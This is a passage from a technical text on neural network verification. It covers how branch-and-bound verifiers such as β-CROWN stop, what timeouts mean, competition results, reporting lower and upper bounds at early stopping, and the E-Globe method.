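2. Continue only while the lower bound is negative, the upper bound is at least 0, the gap exceeds δ and the list has fewer than η entries.
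3. Take up to n subproblems off the list and split each on one ReLU.
4. Compute lower and upper bounds for all the new subproblems in parallel.
5. Discard the subproblems whose lower bounds prove the property, and put the others on the list.
6. Set the global bounds to the smallest lower and upper bounds on the list, and return to step 2.

The loop ends with an answer when the lower bound reaches 0, the list is empty, or the upper bound becomes negative. The limits δ and η can also end the loop while the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is nonnegative, which leaves the sign of f* unknown.

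With δ = 0, the tolerance never stops the search, because a negative lower bound and a non-negative upper bound always leave a positive gap. With δ = 0.01, the search would stop at a lower bound of −0.005 and an upper bound of 0.001. The worst-case value lies between these bounds, and one more split might have determined its sign.

The memory limit matters because each pass removes n subproblems from the list and can add 2n back. Wang and colleagues used n = 1,024 for the networks in their main comparison. If the verifier discarded nothing, a list that started with one subproblem could exceed a million entries after 986 passes.

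In principle, completeness does not require much memory. A verifier that handles one subproblem at a time and always continues with the deepest one never stores more than N + 1 subproblems, which is a few thousand for a typical image network. But this search order leaves most of the GPU's parallelism unused and can delay finding a counterexample elsewhere in the tree. Changing the search order can therefore avoid the memory limit, but not the worst-case running time.

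The theorem assumes that the search can examine all 2^N sign combinations, so it applies to the loop only when δ = 0 and the list has no limit. The experiments added a time limit, which is not one of the loop's four conditions. The right response to an undecided run depends on why it stopped.

| Reason for stopping | What could settle the property |
|---|---|
| The time ran out | A longer run, faster bounds or better splits |
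| The list reached η | A higher limit or a search that goes deep first |
| The gap fell to δ | A smaller δ |
| A fully split subproblem kept a negative bound | An exact linear program for that subproblem |

Longer runs help in the first case but may be useless in the last. If a tool reports "unknown" without the reason, the user has to guess which remedy applies.

### Timeouts with a one-hour limit

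Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on three networks for small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They tested 100 properties per network, with a time limit of one hour per property. The table gives the share of properties on which selected verifiers timed out.

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet (mixed-integer solver, random splits) | 68% | 46% | 40% |
| LP bounds, BaBSR splits | 36% | 49% | 39% |
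| LP bounds, learned splits | 33% | 15% | 4% |
| Fast-and-Complete (Xu and colleagues) | 17% | 9% | 1% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR splits | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| β-CROWN, FSB splits | 3% | 2% | 0% |

Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the few splits that BaBSR ranks highest, computes bounds for each, and picks the one that tightens the bounds most. On the Base network, FSB halved the number of β-CROWN timeouts.

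The figures for the other verifiers come from their original papers, so the machines differed and the table does not isolate the effect of the algorithm. Wang and colleagues also ran β-CROWN with FSB on different hardware, which gives a cleaner comparison because the algorithm is the same. On one CPU core, it explored an average of 7,886 branches per property on the Base network and timed out on four properties. On a GPU, it explored 208,018 branches and timed out on three. The GPU run was about twice as fast on average, but exploring 26 times as many branches settled only one more property. On the Wide network, exploring 43 times as many branches settled two more.

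The GPU run explored about 1,800 branches per second, or 6.3 million in an hour, enough to exhaust a full tree for about 22 unstable ReLUs. These networks have thousands of ReLUs, so a search can cover very little of a full tree. The verifier succeeds on most properties because its bounds close subproblems early. When they don't, another hour of search makes little difference.

On the same GPU, turning parts of the bound optimisation on or off also changed the number of timeouts on the Base network from three to as many as six.

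Average running times can mislead when some runs time out. β-CROWN with FSB averaged 118 seconds on the Base network. If each of its three timeouts counts as 3,600 seconds, they contribute 108 of the 118 seconds, and the other 97 properties averaged about 10.5 seconds. With a ten-hour limit, the overall average could rise to about 1,090 seconds even though the verifier was no slower on any property.

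### Limits in the annual competition

The annual competition uses much shorter limits because it caps each benchmark at six hours. The aircraft benchmark, ACAS Xu, has 186 instances, so Kaulen and colleagues set the limit at 116 seconds per instance. SafeNLP, a benchmark of small networks that classify sentences, has 1,080 instances with a 20-second limit each, for a total of exactly six hours.

The cap keeps the organisers' work manageable. In 2025, running seven tools on 25 benchmarks could have taken up to 1,050 hours, or about 44 days on a single machine. The schedule in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) left 24 days between the first tool runs and the presentation of the results.

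Verifying the aircraft networks originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all 186 instances within the 116-second limit. The networks and properties have not changed, so the early timeouts were due to the tools and hardware of the time.

On the main track's 16 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 instances, NeuralSAT 2,437, PyRAT 2,092, CORA 1,872, nnenum 1,596 and NNV 1,101. SobolBox received credit for 1,439, but its "unsat" answers are not proofs. Some tools entered only part of the track; nnenum, for example, entered 11 benchmarks. The table compares the three leading tools on selected benchmarks, and its last row covers the whole track except SoundnessBench, TinyImageNet and TLL Verify Bench.

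| Benchmark | Instances | Limit per instance | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 116 s | 186 | 186 | 185 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 20 s | 1,080 | 1,070 | 978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 s | 129 | 112 | 86 |
| 13 benchmarks together | 2,417 | varies | 2,318 | 2,210 | 1,957 |

On these 13 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN left 99 instances (4.1%) unsolved. NeuralSAT got no credit for 8.6% and PyRAT for 19%. These rates depend heavily on safeNLP, which supplies 45% of the instances and uses networks with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Without safeNLP, α,β-CROWN's unsolved share rises to 7.4%. Of its 99 unsolved instances, 71 come from CIFAR-100, which uses much larger image networks.

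These rates depend partly on the instances and time limits chosen for each benchmark. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that CROWN could verify without branching, to make it harder. The CORA benchmark has a short time limit to encourage fast verification. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs, and allows three times as long for the rewritten versions. Solved rates of 95% on one benchmark and 65% on another are therefore weak evidence of how verifiers would perform on a new network.

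Conditions are also only roughly equal between tools. Each team chose from machines of similar cost, some with a GPU and one with 64 virtual processors but no GPU. Startup took 0.9 seconds for nnenum and 14.2 seconds for NNV. NNV's startup would have used most of safeNLP's 20-second limit, so the organisers adjusted the limits for this overhead.

### What a timeout means

A timeout is not evidence that the property is violated or that it holds, even after an hour-long search for a counterexample. On the SAT ReLU benchmark, the property held in all 41 instances that PyRAT left unsolved, but of the 82 that NNV left unsolved, it held in 48 and failed in 34. Every property in SoundnessBench is false, so every unsolved instance there has a counterexample that the tool missed.

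After a timeout, one could estimate the odds that the property holds from the tool's results on very similar problems. If PyRAT timed out on another formula of this kind, the better guess would be that the property is true. But this estimate would not apply to another tool or benchmark, and it would not prove the property.

Whether a run times out also depends on the tool. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that in the 2022 competition nnenum solved many instances that PeregriNN did not, and vice versa, although both performed competitively on fully connected networks. Running two verifiers in parallel can therefore settle more properties than giving one of them twice the time.

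Timeouts also lower a network's verified accuracy, which is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. An undecided image counts as a failure. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues proved 69.9% of 1,000 images robust. Attacks showed that at most 84.2% could be robust, which left 14.3% undecided.

### Is "complete" a misleading label?

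PyRAT's developers claim that it is complete "given enough time", and nnenum's developers also claim completeness. On the SAT ReLU benchmark, PyRAT solved 59 of 100 instances and nnenum solved 44. These results don't contradict the claims, because completeness doesn't guarantee an answer within a time limit. But a user who expects a complete tool to always return an answer would not get one for about half of these instances.

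The label "complete" is also a poor guide to which tool will answer more often. In the one-hour comparison, β-CROWN with FSB timed out on 3% of the Base properties, compared with 36% for LP bounds with BaBSR. Yet the LP-based verifiers solve their fully split subproblems with a linear programming solver, so apart from rounding they meet the conditions of the finite-tree proof, while β-CROWN's 20 gradient steps can leave such a subproblem undecided.

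Defenders of the term can reply that, after a timeout, the user of a complete verifier knows that a long enough run would settle the property. CROWN without branching computes one bound and stops, so extra time cannot improve its answer. On a digit network trained to resist attacks, it proved 1% of 200 images robust in about 0.1 seconds each. β-CROWN with branch and bound proved 70.5% of the same images robust in an average of 21 seconds each.

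This reply is correct, but most of the benefit does not require completeness. Input bisection with converging bounds also improves with more time, and it can run forever only when f* = 0. Completeness adds a guarantee for that borderline case.

Users also cannot tell from completeness how long a run will take. After an hour without an answer, the search might finish at the next split or need thousands of years. The only general limit is the 2^N count, which is far too large to be useful for planning a run.

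## The bound reported when the search is stopped early

When a search runs out of time, it has computed a lower bound on f for every part of the input set. The smallest of these is a proven lower bound on f*, and the smallest value of f at any tested input is an upper bound. Reporting both gives the user more information than reporting only "timeout", although the lower bound can be far from f*.

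### Why the bound holds at every moment

Consider all the subproblems that the search has not split further, including those it has discarded. Call them S₁, …, S_k, and let L_i be the lower bound on S_i. Together they cover C. At the start this is true because the only subproblem is C itself, and it stays true because each split replaces a subproblem by two that cover it. Since f is continuous and C is closed and bounded, f reaches its minimum at some input x*. That input lies in at least one subproblem S_j, so

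min over i of L_i ≤ L_j ≤ f(x*) = f*.

Wang and colleagues use this argument to prove that β-CROWN is sound. The argument requires only that the subproblems cover C and that each bound is valid, so it also holds for input bisection, sigmoids and multipliers that have not converged. Rounding can still make the global lower bound wrong unless the verifier rounds outward.

The argument can fail if an implementation stops in the middle of a split. β-CROWN takes a batch of subproblems off its list and bounds their children together. If the time limit interrupts this step, the subproblems left on the list no longer cover C. The verifier must therefore keep each parent's bound until it has bounded both children.

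### When the bound rises

A valid bound can still get worse during the search, as CROWN's bound did when the verifier split the two-input network on x first. To prevent this, each child inherits its parent's bound if its own is lower. Each split then replaces a subproblem with two whose bounds are at least as high. This cannot lower the minimum over all subproblems, so the global lower bound never decreases.

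A verifier could instead report the best global lower bound so far, which is also valid but can be weaker than the bound with inheritance. Suppose two subproblems A and B have bounds −0.1 and −0.5. Splitting A gives two children with computed bounds of −0.4, and splitting B then gives two with −0.2. The global lower bound rises from −0.5 to −0.4 without inheritance, but to −0.2 with it, because A's children keep A's bound of −0.1.

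The global lower bound rises only when the subproblem with the lowest bound improves. If several are tied for lowest, all of them must improve. Splitting any other subproblem may help finish the proof later, but it leaves the reported bound unchanged.

Worst-first search, which always splits the subproblem with the lowest bound, reaches a global lower bound of at least t in as few splits as any other order. This holds if children inherit their parents' bounds and if the way a subproblem is split and bounded does not depend on when the search reaches it. Any search must then split every subproblem whose bound is below t before it can report a bound of at least t. Worst-first search splits only those subproblems before it reaches t, because the subproblem it takes always has the current global lower bound.

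The constant network with interval arithmetic shows how much the splitting order can matter. The bound on a box of width w is m − w. With m = 0.001, the verifier can discard a box only after twelve halvings, so every order needs 4,095 splits to prove the property. Depth-first search uses its first 2,048 splits on the initial cut and the left half, [−1, 0.5]. The right half still has its original bound, so the global lower bound is −1.499. After the same number of splits, worst-first search has cut the whole interval into boxes no wider than 3/2,048, and its global lower bound is about −0.0005.

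Parallel hardware reduces the difference that the order of splitting makes. With a batch size of 1,024, β-CROWN splits every subproblem on its list in each round until the list holds more than 1,024. If it starts from one subproblem and discards none, this takes eleven rounds. The order affects which subproblems it splits only after that.

Some search orders aim for counterexamples instead. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents Oliva, a tool that ranks subproblems by how likely they are to contain a counterexample, based on each subproblem's lower bound and the number of splits that led to it. In the paper's small example, the first split gives two subproblems with bounds of −1.8 and −2. Oliva splits the one with −2 and finds a real counterexample in one of its children after visiting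 five subproblems, compared with seven for a first-come-first-served search.

Here the order that finds the counterexample also raises the global lower bound, from −2 to −1.8. But these two aims can conflict, because Oliva also favours subproblems with more splits, where less relaxation remains. It may then delay splitting a subproblem near the root with a very low bound, which keeps the global lower bound low. Zhang and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 80 times on colour photographs, and find Oliva particularly efficient on violated properties. These results measure the time taken to reach an answer but not the quality of the bound before then.

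### A proof stopped after eight bisections

With the triangle relaxation, bisecting the constant network's input domain leaves one open box after each round, and the lower bound on that box after n rounds is m − (2/3)/2ⁿ. The upper bound is exact from the start because f equals m at every tested input. For m = 0.001, the search proceeds as follows.

| Bisections | Global lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
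|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6657 | 0.001 | 0.6667 |
| 4 | −0.0407 | 0.001 | 0.0417 |
| 8 | −0.0016 | 0.001 | 0.0026 |
| 9 | −0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.0013 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |

A verifier that stops after eight bisections can report that f* lies between −0.0016 and 0.001. This interval contains 0, so the verifier cannot determine whether the property holds. Two more bisections narrow the interval to between about 0.0003 and 0.001, which proves the property and also gives a lower bound on the margin.

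### What discarding loses

Many verifiers would not report that last interval. A verifier that discards subproblems once their bounds reach 0, without keeping those bounds, can conclude at the end only that f* ≥ 0. Keeping the smallest of them requires storing only one number and gives a proven margin. That margin is usually smaller than the true one, because the verifier stops tightening a subproblem's bound once it reaches 0.

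In the published β-CROWN loop, both global bounds are minima over the subproblems still on the list. This doesn't change the lower bound during the search, since every discarded subproblem has a lower bound of at least 0 and every listed one has a negative lower bound. But if the tested input with the smallest value belongs to a discarded subproblem, the loop drops that value and the upper bound can rise. The upper bound remains valid, but the reported gap is wider than necessary.

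Stopping at the first counterexample also leaves f* unknown. In the earlier example of a network that is 0 up to x = 1.9 and then falls, the midpoint search stopped at an input with f ≈ −0.006, while the true worst-case value is −0.1. The counterexample proves that the property is false, but a user who wants to know how badly the network can fail needs a longer search.

To find f* itself, the verifier may discard a subproblem only when its lower bound is at least U, the current upper bound. If the list becomes empty, the minimiser x* lies in a discarded subproblem, whose lower bound was at least the value of U when it was discarded. U never increases if the verifier keeps its best input, so f* ≥ U. Since U is the value of f at an actual input, f* ≤ U also holds, and therefore f* = U.

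Finding f* exactly takes more work than finding its sign. For the constant network with m = 0.001, U equals 0.001 from the first test onward, and the lower bound on the box around 0 approaches 0.001 but never reaches it. Bisection therefore runs forever, although it proves f* ≥ 0 in ten rounds. One activation split gives f* exactly. With bisection, the verifier has to accept a tolerance, and a tolerance of 0.0001 takes 13 rounds.

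MathWorks, which provides a MATLAB interface to α,β-CROWN, tells users that β-CROWN can return exact output bounds for piecewise linear networks but needs significant memory and time to do so. Exact bounds require a search for f* itself, so a run that stops once it has determined the sign of f* does not provide them.

### What tools return at a timeout

Every branch-and-bound run that tests inputs has this interval, but the software around the verifier may not report it. ADA Research documents a Python function that runs α,β-CROWN with a default limit of 600 seconds. According to its documentation, the function returns the running time and one of the results "sat", "unsat", "timeout" or "unknown", but no bound. A program that calls it therefore cannot distinguish a run that stopped with a bound of −0.0003 from one that stopped with a bound of −0.67. An optional setting multiplies the running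 time of a timeout by a penalty, ten by default, which is useful for comparing tools but not for learning about the network.

Boetius and colleagues give a similar generic algorithm for ordinary verification. It computes lower and upper bounds for each box but outputs only "Violated" or "Satisfied". The competition also scores answers rather than bounds, so developers have little reason to report an interval there. To report one, a verifier would only need to keep the best input it has found and the smallest lower bound over boxes that together cover the input region.

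### β-CROWN stopped after a few minutes

Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN as an incomplete verifier, one that returns whatever it has proved when time runs out. Among other things, they measured verified accuracy and compared it with an upper limit from projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly moves an input in the direction that most reduces f. The table shows four of their networks, each tested on 1,000 images. PRIMA is a method that uses constraints on several neurons at once.

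| Network | CROWN | PRIMA | β-CROWN stopped early | Upper limit from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP 8×100 | 18.2% | 42.8% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 15.8% | 59.8% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 42.1% | 48.3% | 51.6% | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 24.1% | 24.8% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

Early stopping left 5 of the 1,000 images undecided on the convolutional network ConvSmall and 200 on the fully connected MLP 8×100, although the verifier spent about 7 seconds per image on ConvSmall and 103 on MLP 8×100. The MLP result comes from both β-CROWN and a mixed-integer solver, which for these small networks used most of the time budget to tighten some neuron intervals before the search began.

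Verified accuracy depends only on the sign of the final lower bound, but in a second experiment Wang and colleagues measured the bound itself. For 100 random test images on each of two networks, they plotted the lower bounds from β-CROWN and from SDP-FO, a semidefinite programming method, against the value PGD found. Semidefinite relaxations also constrain products of neuron values, so they can be much tighter than linear ones, but they take far longer to compute. β-CROWN's bound was closer than SDP-FO's to PGD's value on all the images. β-CROWN took 3 minutes per bound, while SDP-FO took an average of 178 minutes.

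β-CROWN's bound rose quickly in the four searches that Wang and colleagues plotted over time. SDP-FO's bounds were so loose during its first three minutes that they fell outside the plotted range. A method that eventually produces a good bound can therefore still be a poor choice under a short time limit.

Most of the benefit comes from splitting. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, linear programs without splitting verified 21.5% of 200 images in about 16 minutes each, even with the tightest neuron intervals tested, while β-CROWN, which uses splitting, verified 46.5% in 32 seconds each. Other branch-and-bound methods also did well when stopped after three minutes. On the digit network where β-CROWN verified 70.5%, a version without its multipliers, which imitates Xu and colleagues' method, verified 66.0%, compared with 43.4% for SDP-FO.

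### Ranges for robust accuracy

If a verifier leaves some images undecided, its results still bound the network's robust accuracy. Suppose the verifier proves V of n images robust and leaves T undecided, and the network misclassifies each of the others or has a known counterexample for it. The number of robust images is V if every undecided image has a counterexample and V + T if none does, so robust accuracy on these images lies between V/n and (V + T)/n.

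Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake presented results this way in their 2019 paper *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, but as ranges for the error rate. Timeouts count as errors at the upper end of the range and as robust images at the lower end. A longer run can only narrow the range, because each additional image it decides either raises the lower end or reduces the upper one.

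The range is 62.0% to 82.0% for MLP 8×100 and 72.7% to 73.2% for ConvSmall. These limits are guaranteed only for the 1,000 images tested, apart from numerical errors. Extending them to other images by treating the 1,000 as a random sample adds about 3 percentage points of uncertainty in each direction, which is small compared with the MLP's range but larger than ConvSmall's entire range.

Ranges also prevent false comparisons. Wang and colleagues tested several CIFAR-10 networks on the same 200 images with the same permitted change to each pixel. Three of them were:

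- CNN-A-Adv, 44.0% to 50.0%
- CNN-A-Adv-4, 46.0% to 49.5%
- CNN-A-Mix-4, 50.5% to 57.5%

Verified accuracy alone would rank CNN-A-Adv-4 above CNN-A-Adv, but their ranges overlap, so the true order could be the reverse. CNN-A-Mix-4 is more robust than both on these images, because its lower limit exceeds their upper limits. It exceeds CNN-A-Adv's upper limit by only one image.

### E-Globe and the upper bound

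A loose upper bound makes the gap look larger than the uncertainty in the lower bound. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, combine β-CROWN's lower bounds with a stronger method for finding low values of f. For an unstable ReLU with input z and output y, they introduce two variables p and q with

z = p − q,  y = p,  p ≥ 0,  q ≥ 0,  pq = 0.

The last equation forces p or q to be 0. If q = 0, then y = z and z ≥ 0. If p = 0, then y = 0 and z ≤ 0. The constraints describe the ReLU exactly, so every solution corresponds to running the network on some input, and the value of f at any solution is a valid upper bound.

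Because the equation pq = 0 is nonlinear, the solver may find only a local minimum. Once it has determined which of p and q is 0 for every neuron, its solution is the best one for that combination of signs under standard regularity conditions, but another combination may give a lower value. After each split, the solver starts from the previous solution, which made it two to five times faster in a test on one case.

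For numerical reasons, the solver requires only pq ≤ c, with c between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵. Li and colleagues say that this changes the upper bound by less than 10⁻⁵, but the effect can be larger on the constant network. At x = 0, the constraint allows p = q = √c for ReLU(x), so the solver can return m − √c instead of m. With m = 0.001 and c = 10⁻⁵, the returned value would be about −0.002, a false violation. Running the real network on the returned input avoids the error.

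The experiments used fully connected networks with two hidden layers. On ten digit images with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, E-Globe's upper bound was on average 0.43 above f* and took 1.4 seconds. The lower bound from CROWN with optimised slopes was 35.5 below f*. With changes of up to 0.01, the upper bound was 0.0004 above f* and the lower bound was 0.47 below it. On 100 CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 0.03, E-Globe's upper bound was on average 0.003 above f*, compared with 0.204 for PGD.

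The comparison with PGD is less favourable to E-Globe than it looks. Li and colleagues say that PGD gives no upper bound when it finds no counterexample, and credit it with bounds in only 42% of these cases. But the value of f at any input is a valid upper bound, whether or not it is negative. One PGD run took about 0.002 seconds, so 500 runs from different starting points would fit into one second. Giving both methods equal time would show how much of E-Globe's advantage remains.

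E-Globe stops when the gap is at most a chosen tolerance ε, its list is empty or it reaches an iteration limit. It also stops early if either bound determines the sign of f*, unless the user asks for the gap. On one hard CIFAR-10 image, a mixed-integer solver needed over 2,000 seconds to find f*. E-Globe's upper bound was close to f* after a few rounds, and almost all the later reduction in the gap came from the lower bound. Its speed advantage grew as ε increased from 0.01 to 1. Li and colleagues claim speed-ups of two to three orders of magnitude over mixed-integer programming, depending on ε, but they plot speed-up against ε for only one image.

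Li and colleagues class E-Globe as incomplete but say it handles nearly all instances in practice. With ε = 0.01, it may stop at a lower bound of −0.005 and an upper bound of 0.005, which leaves the sign of f* open. It then reports this interval, whereas a δ-complete procedure would choose one of two answers. They also say that every result comes with an interval no wider than ε, but the interval can be wider when the iteration limit or an early decision ends the search.

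A more serious error is that the printed pseudocode replaces the global lower bound with the largest of its old value and the two children's bounds. If the children have bounds of −0.5 and 0.3, this rule gives 0.3, and the verifier would declare the network safe although the first child may contain a violation. According to the accompanying explanation, the update uses all remaining subproblems, which is valid if it takes their smallest bound.

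### What a negative bound is worth

A negative lower bound L proves that f ≥ L on the whole input set. Whether this weaker property is useful depends on what f measures. In ReluVal's steering example, the angle must never exceed 20, so f is 20 minus the angle. Interval arithmetic without splitting gives a bound of −2, which proves that the angle never exceeds 22. If the vehicle can tolerate an angle of 22, an engineer could stop the search there.

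For a classifier, L = −0.0016 proves that no other class's score can exceed the correct class's score by more than 0.0016, but it does not guarantee the correct answer. The bound is easier to interpret if a softmax converts the scores to probabilities, because the correct class then has at least e^L times the probability of any other class. This factor is 99.8% for L = −0.0016 but only 14% for L = −2.

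The bound gives much less information about f* itself. In the steering example, the largest possible angle is 16, so f* is 4, but the first bound is −2. For the networks built from logical formulas, the first bound was the same whether or not the formula was satisfiable. A very negative bound may therefore be due to a bad network or a loose relaxation.

The midpoint of the interval is no better as an estimate. After eight bisections of the constant network, the midpoint is −0.0003, but f* is 0.001, the upper end of the interval. In Li and colleagues' test with the larger changes to digit images, the upper bound was about 80 times closer to f* than the lower bound from CROWN with optimised slopes. The upper bound after a strong attack is therefore probably the better single estimate of f*, though only the lower bound can prove the property.

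Early bounds can also help to decide which undecided cases to run for longer. A case that stopped at −0.001 is more promising than a similar one that stopped at −10. This is only a heuristic. The constant network with m = 0.001 has a bound of −0.0016 after eight bisections and needs two more to finish. With m = 0, the bound is closer to 0 after nine bisections, at −0.0013, but the search will never finish.

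The history of the bound is more informative than its last value. For m = 0.001, the bound rises by 0.0026 in the eighth bisection, and each later rise is half the one before. Extending this pattern gives a limit of −0.0016 + 0.0026 = 0.001, which equals f*. For m = 0, the same calculation gives a limit of 0, so more time may not help. Bounds on trained networks need not follow this pattern, so extrapolation can help the user choose a time limit but cannot replace the proof.
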